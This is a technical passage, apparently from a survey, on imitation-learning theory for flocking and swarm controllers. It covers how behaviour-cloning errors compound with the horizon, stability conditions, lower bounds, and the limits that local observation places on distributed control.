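The group bound already allows for errors passed between agents, because it assumes the maximum cost from any agent's first error onward. It doesn't cover an agent that stops following the learner. Tang and colleagues construct a two-agent game in which the learner matches the expert perfectly in every state the expert visits, so its excess cost is zero. When one agent departs from its instructions, the pair enters a state missing from the demonstrations, and the results under the learner and the expert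 can then differ by an amount proportional to $T$. They are thinking of people with their own interests, such as drivers who ignore a route planner. A drone with a failing motor could also take a flock into unfamiliar states.

### Harmless and correctable errors

Many errors reduce performance far less than the bound allows. If two routes across a grid are equally short and the learner takes the one the expert did not, this counts as an error but does not reduce performance. An agent that waits one step too long in open space may arrive only one step late.

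Ross and colleagues measure how correctable errors are with a number $u$, the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Consider runs in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that it errs there. Going from all expert to all learner in this way takes $T$ such changes, so

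$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le u\,T\,e',$$

where $e'$ is the average error probability in the states that the learner itself reaches. With $u = 2$, $e' = 0.1\%$ and 100 steps, the excess cost is at most 0.2. In groups, $u$ is small only if no agent can cause what Tang and colleagues call a "car crash", a joint mistake from which even the expert could not recover for the rest of the run.

Behaviour cloning makes $e$ small, though, and $e'$ may be much larger. If the expert could free the jammed robots in one step by backing one of them out, $u$ would be only 1. But the learner errs at every step of a jam, so $e'$ is 10% although $e$ is 0.1%, and the bound is again 10. An error that the expert could easily correct still leads to many more errors if the learner has never seen the correction. Methods such as DAgger, which query the expert on states the learner reaches, are designed to reduce $e'$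 directly.

Some learners return to familiar states without such help. Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ as the length of time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than the number of decisions. For example, if the learner always returns to the expert's path within five steps, it makes about $Te = 0.1$ errors in 100 steps and loses at most five steps to each, so it loses at most about 0.5 steps in expectation.

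### When the horizon penalty disappears

The quadratic bound starts from a given error probability, but engineers usually have a given number of demonstrations. The usual analysis bounds the average error $e$ after $n$ demonstration runs at roughly $1/n$, times a factor for the complexity of the policy, and then multiplies by $T^2$. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that combining these steps can be far too pessimistic, even though each is tight for some problems.

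In the doorway example, every demonstration contains one decision at the door. After $n$ demonstrations, the learner's error probability there is of order $1/n$, however long the robots travel afterwards. Averaged over the whole run, $e$ is then of order $1/(nT)$ and $T^2 e$ is of order $T/n$, so the excess cost grows only linearly with the horizon.

Foster and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a deterministic expert. Their premises are as follows:

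- The set $\Pi$ of policies that training can choose from contains the expert exactly, a condition called realizability.
- The same parameters serve every time step, so $\Pi$ does not have to grow with the horizon.
- The total cost of a run lies between 0 and some number $R$.
- Training minimizes log loss, which adds up $-\log$ of the probability that the learner gives to each action the expert took.

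With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess cost is then at most

$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The horizon does not appear. If a run costs 1 when there is a collision and 0 otherwise, the bound for 1,000 steps is the same as for 100.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. This probability is the same whether one follows the expert's run or the learner's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. In a run with a disagreement, the learner does at most $R$ worse than the expert. Minimizing log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable, and standard statistical theory then bounds the probability of any disagreement in a run, without a factor of $T$.

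| Growth of the excess cost with $T$, for a fixed number of demonstrations | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a run has a fixed limit | None | Linear |
| Every step can cost up to 1 | Linear | Quadratic |

A flocking network uses the same parameters throughout a run, so it belongs in the middle column. The formula's scaling is more useful than its value. The network in the 2020 version of *Neural Flocking* has about 34,000 parameters. If $\Pi$ contains every possible setting of them at 32 bits each, the bound falls below $R$ only when $n$ exceeds about 6 million runs, and the training set had 200. With a finer measure of complexity, the bound would fall below $R$ with fewer runs.

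In experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert, which guarantees realizability. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs could not earn more in total. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, lengthening the run from 50 to 500 steps did not noticeably widen the gap between learner and expert. The gap grew in a bracket-completion task and, slightly, in a driving task. In these two tasks, the expert networks' weights also grew with run length, which Foster and colleagues interpret as a sign that longer tasks needed more complex policies.

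### What remains of the case for interaction

The quadratic bound had been a main theoretical argument for interactive methods, which can achieve linear growth when errors are correctable. Foster and colleagues show that behaviour cloning also achieves linear growth under their assumptions. They also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which every imitation method has an expected excess cost of at least a constant times $T/n$, even when it can query the expert during training and $u = 1$. So no interactive method can improve on cloning in general without further assumptions about the policy class.

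Interaction still reduces the growth with $T$ if each time step has its own policy. It can also help when the expert's behaviour is hard to imitate at one step but the resulting mistake is easy to correct at the next. Foster and colleagues give a two-step problem in which an interactive learner can ignore the complicated first action and learn only the correction, while a learner trained by behaviour cloning must learn the first action and needs far more demonstrations.

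The comparison also depends on how data is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts individual labelled states, and proves that a version of DAgger that labels one state per round can beat behaviour cloning when errors are easy to correct. Counting labels is often more realistic for an MPC expert, because each label requires solving a separate optimization problem.

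Realizability is the most doubtful premise for learned swarms. Bagnell called it "generally far too strict" in 2015. An agent that observes five neighbours cannot always reproduce a controller that uses the positions of thirty agents, so some error remains however many demonstrations it receives. Foster and colleagues note that if this error is $e_0$ per step, the excess cost of ordinary classification-based cloning can include a term of order $RTe_0$. When every step can cost up to 1, $R = T$ and the term is $T^2e_0$, which is again quadratic in the length of the run. Log loss avoids the extra factor of $T$ only under a stricter condition on how closely the best available policy matches the expert over whole runs.

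The results of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) fit this explanation. In tasks where the learner could observe only part of the state, the error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the horizon, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of its action predictions, while DAgger's error grew less. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks with a realizable expert, so the main cause may be that the learner cannot represent the expert, rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

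Noise in the expert's answers can also make the error depend on the horizon again. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a problem in which random corruption of the actions hides a learner's rare errors. For a fixed discrepancy in the noisy data, the true discrepancy over a whole run can grow with the square root of the horizon. An MPC solver that sometimes stops at a poor solution might have a similar effect.

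### Why continuous accelerations need a different measure

An acceleration in a flock can take any value within its limits, so a network trained on squared error may come within a thousandth of the MPC's acceleration but will almost never match it exactly. If every difference counts as an error, then $e = 1$ and the quadratic bound is $T^2$, although the total loss in a run cannot exceed $T$. The probability of at least one disagreement is also 1, so the bound of Foster and colleagues permits the largest possible loss, even though the network in *Neural Flocking* reliably formed flocks.

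More data does not solve this problem. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a learner that estimates a function with a slope of at most 1 from $n$ exact samples. The learner's error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but in the worst case the probability that it matches the function exactly at a new point stays at zero. A network could avoid this only if training recovered the MPC's control law exactly, which is implausible for a function that an optimizer computes.

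Rounding accelerations to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding itself then disturbs the group at nearly every step. Random noise is another option. If the expert and the learner both add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to their accelerations, their possible actions overlap, and log loss becomes squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Suppose their average joint accelerations never differ by more than $d$. The measure of discrepancy that Foster and colleagues use, which runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 2 for no overlap, is then at most

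$$\frac{T d^2}{4\sigma^2}.$$

Keeping this below 0.01 over 100 steps requires $d$ to be at most $\sigma/50$, so the noise has to be at least fifty times as large as the learner's error, and the expert has to fly its demonstrations with that noise. The noise also makes the expert stochastic, and for stochastic experts the guaranteed bound on excess cost generally falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

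Cloning can still work with continuous actions. The walking task in Foster and colleagues' experiments has six of them, and squared error worked about as well there as log loss. However, some networks trained on squared error had roughly the same held-out loss but quite different rewards, so held-out loss did not reliably predict performance.

A useful bound for flocking has to measure errors by distance. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the learner's and the expert's joint accelerations in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$. Suppose that changing one joint acceleration by a distance $d$, with the learner in control from then on, changes the remaining cost by at most $Ld$. Now let the expert control the first part of a run and the learner the rest, and move the handover one step at a time. Each move changes a single action, in a state that the expert visits, so the total is

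$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le L \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[d_t].$$

Simchowitz and colleagues use this bound, which requires no exact matches and is linear in $T$ if $L$ is constant. But $L$ depends on everything the learner does after the change. It can stay small over any horizon if the learner's later actions bring the group back towards its original path, but it can grow exponentially with $T$ if they push the group further away. Training on the expert's data does not control which happens because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it guarantees a match only near the expert's own runs.

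## Why stability decides whether errors fade or grow

The constant $L$ in that bound measures how much one wrong acceleration can cost over the rest of a run. To see what controls it, take a system whose state is a single number, and let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the learner's state and the expert's after $t$ steps. Suppose that every step multiplies the existing distance by a factor $m$, and that the learner then adds a new error of size $e$:

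$$\Delta_{t+1} = m\,\Delta_t + e, \qquad \Delta_0 = 0.$$

With $m = 0.9$ the distance settles at $10e$, because at that point each step removes a tenth of it, which is exactly what the new error adds. With $m = 1.1$ the distance is

$$\Delta_{50} = e\,\frac{1.1^{50} - 1}{1.1 - 1} \approx 1{,}164\,e$$

after 50 steps and about $138{,}000\,e$ after 100. With $m = 1$ it is simply $50e$ after 50 steps. A learner whose error is 0.001 at every step would therefore end up 0.01, 1.16 or 0.05 away from the expert, although its action error is the same in all three systems.

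### Incremental stability

The state of a group has many coordinates, and a deviation can fade in some directions while it grows in others. Incremental stability extends the case $m = 0.9$ to such systems. It means that two runs from nearby states, with slightly different inputs, stay close, and that the effect of any past difference dies away. Zhang and colleagues use an exponential version:

$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \;\le\; K\rho^{\,t-1}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; K\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|.$$

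Here $u_k$ is the input, or action, at step $k$, primes mark the second run, $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and $K \ge 1$ allows a deviation to grow for a while before it fades. If both runs start in the same state and their inputs never differ by more than $e$, their states stay within $Ke/(1-\rho)$ of each other. For $K = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, this bound is again $10e$.

The definition can apply to the dynamics alone, where the inputs are fixed sequences of actions that do not depend on the state. It can also apply to the dynamics together with a controller, where $u$ is an extra push added to the controller's action. *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) calls this kind of stability a natural condition for imitation, since it makes the expert robust to small perturbations.

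For a rollout, though, the relevant combination is the dynamics with the learner. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if this combination is incrementally stable, the constant from the end of the last section satisfies

$$L \;\le\; \frac{K\,(2 + L_L)}{1-\rho},$$

where $L_L$ is the learner's Lipschitz constant and the cost of each step changes no faster than the state and action do. With $K = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L_L = 1$ the limit is 30, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. A stable expert does not guarantee a stable learner, however.

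### What perfect demonstrations leave out

Suppose action $u$ moves a system from state $x$ to $1.05x + u$, so deviations from zero grow by 5% per step when $u = 0$. The expert applies $u = -0.2x$, which multiplies the deviation by 0.85 at each step instead. Every demonstration starts at $x = 0$ and stays there, so every recorded action is zero.

A learner that always outputs $u = 0$ fits these data perfectly. Its on-expert error is zero, and a million more demonstrations would not change that. Now start both controllers at $x = 0.01$. After 100 steps the learner's state is

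$$0.01 \times 1.05^{100} \approx 1.3,$$

while the expert's is below one billionth. The demonstrations contain no correction because the expert never had anything to correct. A single demonstration from $x = 0.01$ would have shown the action $-0.002$ and, for a linear controller, settled the matter.

Errors can grow even when there are limits on how sharply the controllers can react. If the next state is $x + u$, an expert with $u = -x$ returns to zero in one step, and a learner with $u = x$ doubles its deviation every step. They agree at $x = 0$, and both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the learner's loss can be of order $2^T$ times its action error on the expert's states, even when the dynamics and both controllers have Lipschitz constants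 of at most 1.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that imitation errors can grow even in a system that settles without constant correction.

### The theorems and their premises

In this setting, the dynamics are deterministic, and they are incrementally stable when the expert is in control. The expert is deterministic and smooth. The learning method receives $n$ complete runs of the expert but no description of the dynamics, and it cannot query the expert or try out actions. On-expert error here means the root-mean-square action error, summed over the steps.

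The main lower bound also assumes that the dynamics are stable on their own. It covers learners that Simchowitz and colleagues call simple. A simple learner chooses its action from the current state alone, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any random noise it adds has the same distribution everywhere. Ordinary deterministic networks with smooth activations belong to this class. The theorem concerns a family of systems in which some method can reduce the on-expert error to order $\epsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as $n$ grows. For every method that returns simple learners, at least one system in the family gives

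$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\ge\; c\,\min\big\{1.05^{\,T}\epsilon_n,\; b\big\},$$

where $c$ is a constant and the ceiling $b$ is lower for classes that allow sharper bends. The factor $1.05^T$ is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A companion theorem rules out the explanation that a few rare disasters dominate the average: losses of this size occur with at least a fixed probability, in problems where the expert's own cost is always zero.

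The other theorems change the premises.

| Dynamics without a controller | Demonstrations | Learner | Loss compared with on-expert error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Expert's runs | Simple | Grows at least like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling |
| Stable | Expert's runs | Smooth on average, but noise may depend on the state | Grows like $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling that falls more slowly with $n$ than on-expert error does |
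| Possibly unstable | Expert's runs | Any, including random learners and learners with memory | Grows at least like $2^T$, up to a ceiling |
| Possibly unstable | Expert's runs, with well-spread states | Smooth and deterministic | Grows at most in proportion to $T$ |

The result for state-dependent noise uses a measure of loss that gives more weight to rare large losses. The result for unstable dynamics requires the state to have at least $8\ln(2T)$ dimensions, or 43 for $T = 100$ steps. A fifteen-agent flock meets this requirement because its state has 60 dimensions.

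All three lower bounds hold for any method that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded costs as well as actions. But they are worst-case results. Each family contains a system on which a given method fails, though most stable systems could still be easy to imitate.

### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems that an observer of the expert cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and an input for each. With the parameters from the paper's simulation, the first coordinate follows

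$$\text{System A: } x \leftarrow 1.125x + 0.1875y + u_x, \qquad \text{System B: } x \leftarrow -0.969x + 0.1875y + u_x.$$

The second coordinate, $y$, shrinks by a quarter per step in both systems, and system A also adds $-0.1875x$ to it. Both systems are stable without any control. System A is stable only because its coordinates are linked. A growing $x$ drives $y$ negative, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back.

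Each system has its own expert, which sets $x$ to zero in one step and keeps it there. In the demonstrations $x$ is therefore always zero, and the recorded inputs are $u_x = -0.1875y$ and $u_y = 0$ in both systems. The states are also the same, so estimating the dynamics from the recordings would not show which system produced them.

A smooth learner is nearly linear close to the origin. If it matches the recordings, its input there must be $u_x = gx - 0.1875y$, with a gain $g$ that the data say nothing about. The $y$ terms cancel, and each step multiplies $x$ by

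$$1.125 + g \;\text{ in system A}, \qquad -0.969 + g \;\text{ in system B}.$$

These two factors are 2.09 apart, so they cannot both lie between $-1$ and $1$. The best compromise, $g = -0.078$, gives growth of about 4.7% per step in both systems. Applying no input would be stable in both, but it would not reproduce the recorded input of $-0.1875y$. When the learner copies that input faithfully, it cancels the link that kept system A stable.

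For the loss to grow, $x$ must first leave zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half the runs in a separate region, where the expert exactly cancels an unknown nonlinear function. The learner can only estimate this function from $n$ examples, so its small errors push $x$ away from zero, in the one direction for which the data contain no correction.

### Simulated learners on the hard system

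They also trained several kinds of learner on a four-dimensional version of system A, with 8,192 demonstrations, and measured how far $x$ strayed from zero in rollouts of up to 32 steps. A network that cloned the expert with squared error did badly, and its rollouts got worse during training even as its loss on held-out demonstrations fell. The standard practice of stopping when the held-out loss is lowest would have selected one of the worse controllers.

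A policy built on a diffusion model strayed less. Diffusion policies that committed to chunks of four or eight actions strayed even less, and their error did not grow exponentially. The system runs without feedback within each chunk, and it is stable without feedback.

Purely random inputs outperformed every learned controller over the longer rollouts. They caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not accumulate. This result depends on the measure, because random inputs keep $x$ small without imitating anything. The system was also designed to make cloning fail, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs in practice.

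### Ways around the lower bounds

Anyone who knows which of the two systems is in use can choose $g$ to suit it. More generally, if the dynamics are known and the expert stabilizes them, a learning method can restrict its search to controllers that also stabilize them, and the bound on $L$ then applies. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this search may take an impractical amount of computation.

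Spreading the data works without such knowledge. If the demonstrations also include states with $x \neq 0$, they show the missing correction. The theorem for well-spread data assumes that the density of states varies gradually over a convex region and that nearly all states lie some margin inside the region's edge. Engineers can spread the data by starting the expert from different states or by adding noise to the expert's actions.

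A learner that is not simple can sometimes succeed with only the original demonstrations. Suppose the next state is either $1.1x + u$ or $-1.1x + u$, and the learner doesn't know which. If it uses $u = gx$ with a fixed gain $g$, the state is multiplied at each step by $g + 1.1$ or $g - 1.1$. These factors are 2.2 apart, so at least one of the two systems must diverge. A controller that alternates between $u = 1.1x$ and $u = -1.1x$ reaches zero within two steps in either system. At worst, its first action multiplies the deviation by 2.2 and its second removes it. A controller with memory could instead infer the sign from one transition. Both kinds of controller solve this example, but the lower bound for unstable dynamics in many dimensions applies to them too.

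Cloning with discrete actions also needs stability. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) study cloning when each action is rounded to one of a finite set. They show that the loss from rounding grows only polynomially with the horizon if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. Gradual change in the action itself is not enough, because error can grow exponentially even when the learner and expert are both Lipschitz.

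### Which premises hold for a flock

The agents in *Neural Flocking* are point masses that respond to accelerations, and these dynamics are not incrementally stable. If two runs receive the same accelerations but start with slightly different velocities, the gap between them keeps widening, though not exponentially. A constant acceleration error $e$ shifts an agent by about $\tfrac12 e\tau^2$ after a time $\tau$. A run of 1,000 steps lasts 100 time units at the simulation's time step of 0.1. Over that run, an uncorrected error of 0.001, less than a thousandth of the acceleration limit of 1.5, shifts an agent by about 5 units, more than twice the minimum separation of 2. Point masses therefore need feedback, and errors can grow exponentially only if that feedback pushes agents in the wrong direction.

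Even the expert MPC does not make a flock incrementally stable in absolute coordinates. If a disturbance shifts or rotates the whole flock, the MPC does not undo it, because the value of its cost function stays the same. Incremental stability can make sense for a flock only if its definition ignores such changes, for instance by comparing the distances between agents.

Whether errors fade or grow depends partly on what the learner outputs. On many robots a fast low-level controller tracks a commanded position, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the system from command to motion is then incrementally stable. *Tune to Learn* (2026) analyses this controller as a damped spring and finds that soft, heavily damped settings reduce the effect of action errors on the robot's position. As a result, policies with higher training loss often did better in closed loop. A learner that commands accelerations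 directly, as in *Neural Flocking*, lacks this stabilising effect.

The assumption that the dynamics are unknown does not hold for swarms, which is an advantage. Roy and colleagues had the equations of motion, so they could in principle have required the learner to be stable. Ordinary behaviour cloning ignores these equations and would return the same network from the same data if the agents obeyed different ones. Knowing the dynamics helps only if the training or a later check uses them, and it is hard to prove that a network with dozens of inputs stabilizes a whole flock.

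The data probably help more. Every demonstration in *Neural Flocking* begins with scattered agents, so the expert spends the early part of each run closing gaps and avoiding collisions, unlike in the example where every demonstration sat at $x = 0$. The results suggest that these demonstrations were enough for typical starts, since the 2020 network formed a flock in all 100 test runs of 1,000 steps. If its feedback had enlarged deviations in the flock's shape by 5% per step, an error of one millionth of a unit would have grown to a full unit in under 300 steps.

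The theorem for well-spread data still cannot guarantee this result. If the states fill a 60-dimensional box evenly, about 70% of them lie within 1% of the width from some edge, so the required margin must be tiny. The expert also reduces the spread over time, and a controller that shrinks deviations by 15% per step narrows their range to 4% of its original width in 20 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues note that it should be enough for the states to be well spread when pooled across all time steps, which suits a flock that starts scattered. Demonstrations that all began in near-perfect formation would not meet even this weaker condition.

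The expert may well not be smooth. It jumps between swerving left and right, and the collision penalty in the 2019 version of *Neural Flocking* is zero until two agents come within 2 units of each other, then rises with a weight of 100,000. The lower bounds already hold for smooth experts, so a less smooth expert gives no protection from them, and the guarantee for well-spread data no longer applies.

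Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control*, smooth the expert before it is imitated. They replace its hard constraints with a logarithmic penalty that rises gradually as the system approaches a limit, so the expert reacts earlier and less abruptly. This could soften the collision penalty, but it would not by itself remove the choice between passing on the left and on the right, because the two safe paths remain separate however gradual the penalty is.

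### When a flock splits

A flock can also be stable against small errors but fail permanently after a slightly larger one. *Declarative vs Rule-based Control for Flocking Dynamics* (Mehmood, Grosu and colleagues, 2017) treats two agents as linked if they are within an interaction radius of each other, and the flock as fragmented if the links no longer connect all the agents. If the parts head in different directions, the split is permanent. *Neural Flocking* takes its cost function from this study, in which flocks fragmented less under the MPC controllers than under the alternatives.

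Chen (2026), in *Exact Fragmentation and Terminal-Cluster Selection in One-Dimensional Finite-Range Normalized Alignment*, calculates exactly where the point of no return lies in a simpler model. Agents on a line adjust their velocities towards the average of all neighbours closer than a range $r$, at a rate $\kappa$. Take two agents a distance $g_0$ apart that are separating at speed $q_0$. As long as they stay in range, the difference in their velocities decays at rate $2\kappa$, so the gap tends to

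$$g_0 + \frac{q_0}{2\kappa}.$$

If this exceeds $r$, they lose contact before their velocities match and never interact again.

With $r = 10$, $g_0 = 8$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the final gap would be $8 + q_0$. Starting speeds of 1.7 and 1.9 lead to gaps of 9.7 and 9.9, so the two runs stay close. At a starting speed of 2.1, the agents are still separating at a speed of 0.1 when the gap reaches the limit of 10, and 100 time units later they are 20 apart. Raising the starting speed by 0.2 therefore has little effect if it stays below the threshold of 2, but breaks up the pair if it crosses that threshold.

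A centralized MPC would usually pull such a pair back together, because its cost includes every pair at any distance. The learner from the 2019 version may fail to do so, because it observes only its five nearest neighbours. If six or more agents drift away as a group, each agent's five nearest neighbours can all be in that group, and its input then contains no information about the rest of the flock.

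Stability within limits is therefore a more realistic expectation for flocks. Cao and Xie use such a definition, which requires the bound to hold only while the two runs' actions differ by less than a set amount. Engineers with a simulator can also measure stability directly. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, did this for robot arms in twelve manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action and tracked the deviation over the following steps, typically 24. In one version the arm replayed the remaining recorded actions, and in the other the learned policy reacted to the new states.

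Most of the measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they decayed when the arm replayed its actions, and the policy's reactions rarely turned growth into clear decay. On the demonstrations for two of the tasks, errors growing at the median rates would increase by about 24% and 50% over 24 steps. Much of the growth came early, so a shorter test would have overestimated the growth rate.

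Arms in contact with objects are very different from flocks, but the same test would work on a flock if it compared distances between agents and included large disturbances as well as small ones. In Chen's example, changing the starting speed of 1.7 by 0.01 would reveal no problem, but changing it by 0.4 would split the pair.

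## What a local controller cannot see

When half of a flock drifts out of view, the agents in the other half may observe nothing unusual, while the expert would already be turning them round. Two different joint states then look identical to an agent but require different accelerations, so no function of its local observation can be right in both.

### Averaging over hidden states

Let $o$ be an agent's local observation and $a^*$ the acceleration that the expert gives it. Many joint states produce the same $o$, so $a^*$ can vary even when $o$ is fixed. Write $m(o) = \mathbb{E}[a^* \mid o]$ for its average. For any learner $\pi$,

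$$\mathbb{E}\|a^* - \pi(o)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|a^* - m(o)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|m(o) - \pi(o)\|^2.$$

This follows from splitting $a^* - \pi(o)$ into $a^* - m(o)$ and $m(o) - \pi(o)$ and expanding the square. For a fixed $o$, the second part is constant and the first averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same decomposition to compare a student network with its teacher.

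Training can shrink only the last term, and the best the controller can do is output $m(o)$. The other term measures how much the expert's action varies among states that the agent cannot tell apart. A larger network or more demonstrations of the same kind will not change it.

Suppose an agent is flying towards an obstacle. The expert accelerates it by 1 unit to the left if other agents, outside the agent's view, are approaching from the right, and by 1 unit to the right otherwise. If both cases are equally common, training a local controller to minimize squared error favors an output of 0, which has a loss of 1 but makes the agent hit the obstacle. Always swerving left would clear the obstacle every time, but would have a loss of 2 because it would be off by 2 units in half the cases.

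The expert always swerved, so an agent that keeps flying straight soon reaches states that appear in no demonstration. Policy-induced shift can therefore begin even after perfect training on unlimited data.

The average also depends on how often each hidden situation occurs in the training data. If the unseen agents came from the right in 90% of cases during deployment, the best output for the same observation would be 0.8 to the left instead of 0. A monitor for unfamiliar local inputs would not detect this shift, because the local inputs would not have changed.

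Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that, with discrete actions and log loss, the learner reproduces the expert's action probabilities given the learner's observation. They call the resulting difference from the expert the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with its goal at one end and can see only a short distance. The expert knows which end has the goal. The learner has seen the expert move left and right equally often from every position in the middle, so it wanders at random until one end comes into view.

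An agent that sees one cell ahead starts in the middle of a corridor that extends ten cells each way, with the goal at one end. The expert needs 10 steps. A sensible controller with the agent's limited view would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator needs about 81 steps to come within sight of an end and another 10, on average, to reach the goal. That is about 81 more steps than the expert needs, of which 9 come from the limited view and 72 from copying an expert that never needs to search.

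### How large the gap is and when messages close it

Engineers can estimate the gap before training. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) notes that the highest possible agreement between a student and a better-informed teacher depends only on how ambiguous the student's observations are. The paper estimates this limit by grouping each observation with its nearest neighbours in the data and checking how often the teacher's actions agree. The same calculation would work on recordings of a flock. With 24 inputs, though, even the nearest recorded observations may differ noticeably, and the estimate would then include disagreement caused by those visible differences as well as by hidden information.

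*CESMA* (Lin, Debord and colleagues, 2019) studies the multi-agent case. If every set of local policies disagrees with the centralized expert at an average rate of at least $c_p$ in the states the group reaches, the usual bound on excess cost over $T$ steps cannot fall below about $T c_p$, however often the expert relabels those states. This limits what the theory can guarantee, but the real loss may be smaller, and it was negligible in some of the paper's experiments.

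Communication removes this floor as long as an agent receives different messages whenever two joint states look the same to it but require different actions from it. Sending every observation to every agent would meet this condition, but would require as much communication as a centralized controller. Messages only have to carry the information that changes the agent's action, which in some tasks is very little.

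### Eight agents on a circle

Missing information is only part of the difficulty in V-formation. *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (Roy, Smolka and colleagues, 2020) proves three impossibility results for distributed controllers. Two of them assume only that an agent stops accelerating when it and the neighbours it can see already form a perfect V (assumption A1).

Under A1, a group that has split into two perfect Vs stays split if each agent's nearest neighbours all belong to its own V. A group can also get stuck without splitting. For example, a fourth agent may be directly behind the leader of a three-agent V, where it gets the best lift from the two agents ahead on either side. The leader blocks its view, so the formation is not a V. But if each agent observes only its nearest neighbour, every pair looks like a correct V and no agent moves.

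The third result allows larger neighbourhoods. It replaces A1 with two other assumptions:

- **A2:** an agent that already flies in the direction of the average velocity in its neighbourhood may speed up or slow down, but it does not turn.
- **A3:** rotating the whole scene rotates the controller's output by the same angle and changes nothing else.

The proof starts with eight agents spaced evenly around a circle of radius $a$, all flying outwards at speed $b$. Each agent observes only itself and its two nearest neighbours.

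1. Take the agent at the top of the circle, with position $(0, a)$ and velocity $(0, b)$. Its neighbours have velocities $(b/\sqrt2,\, b/\sqrt2)$ and $(-b/\sqrt2,\, b/\sqrt2)$.
2. The sideways parts cancel, so the average of the three velocities is $\big(0,\ (1+\sqrt2)\,b/3\big)$, or about $0.8b$ straight up.
3. The top agent is already flying straight up. By A2, its acceleration has the form $(0, c)$, along its own radius.
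4. Every other agent has the same view, rotated by a multiple of 45°. By A3, each of them also accelerates by $c$ along its own radius.
5. One step later, the eight agents are again evenly spaced on a circle and moving along its radii, so the argument repeats for ever.

The agents cannot form a V because that requires them all to fly in the same direction, and their directions stay 45° apart. Each agent keeps the same two nearest neighbours, so the neighbourhoods never become disconnected. From each agent's local view, its own heading appears to be the right compromise, and its neighbours appear to be the ones that should turn.

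A controller that dropped only A2 would still fail. If the top agent turned 10° to its left, A3 would make every other agent turn 10° to its own left. The group would swirl but remain a regular octagon. The failure depends on A3 and on the controllers being identical and deterministic, even in how they order two equally distant neighbours.

A3 is the easiest of these to drop in practice. A compass gives every drone the same reference direction, and a controller that uses it can respond differently when flying north than when flying east. The network in the V-formation paper can do this too, because it receives relative positions but absolute velocities. Roy and colleagues accept that a fixed heading invalidates the proof, but note that agents could still aim for different speeds or different leaders. Assigned roles settle the choice of leader. In *RSC*, for example, a tree of leaders and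 followers specifies which drone each one follows, so the drones are no longer interchangeable.

Built-in symmetry reduces the number of cases the data must cover, and dropping A3 loses this benefit. Flocking controllers can keep it. *Complex-Valued GNNs for Distributed Basis-Invariant Control of Planar Systems* builds independence from the reference frame into a network that imitates a flocking controller, and this network consistently outperformed a standard one. Flocks have no leader, so the eight agents could slow down and gather around the centre of their circle, which would be an acceptable flock but not a V.

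Perfect octagons don't occur in practice, and a small disturbance breaks the symmetry. But if the controller responds smoothly, a nearly perfect octagon stays nearly perfect for a while, and the agents may be flying apart during that time.

### Passing information from neighbour to neighbour

Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, tested how much relayed information helps a flock. Their expert is a formula instead of an MPC:

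$$a_i^* = -\sum_{j=1}^{N}(v_i - v_j) - \sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_{p_i} U\big(\|p_i - p_j\|\big).$$

The velocity term aligns the agents. The potential $U$ equals $1/d^2 + \log d^2$ at distances $d$ below a cutoff and is constant beyond it. The paper prints a minus sign before the logarithm, but the minimum it describes at $d = 1$ requires a plus. In the main experiments the cutoff and the communication radius are both 1 m, so $U$ only pushes close agents apart, and each agent can observe every other agent that affects this term.

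The velocity term contains everything an agent cannot observe. It simplifies to $-N(v_i - \bar v)$, where $\bar v$ is the flock's average velocity, so the expert's advantage is knowing $\bar v$, a vector of two numbers, and the flock size $N$. This makes flocking a favourable case for communication.

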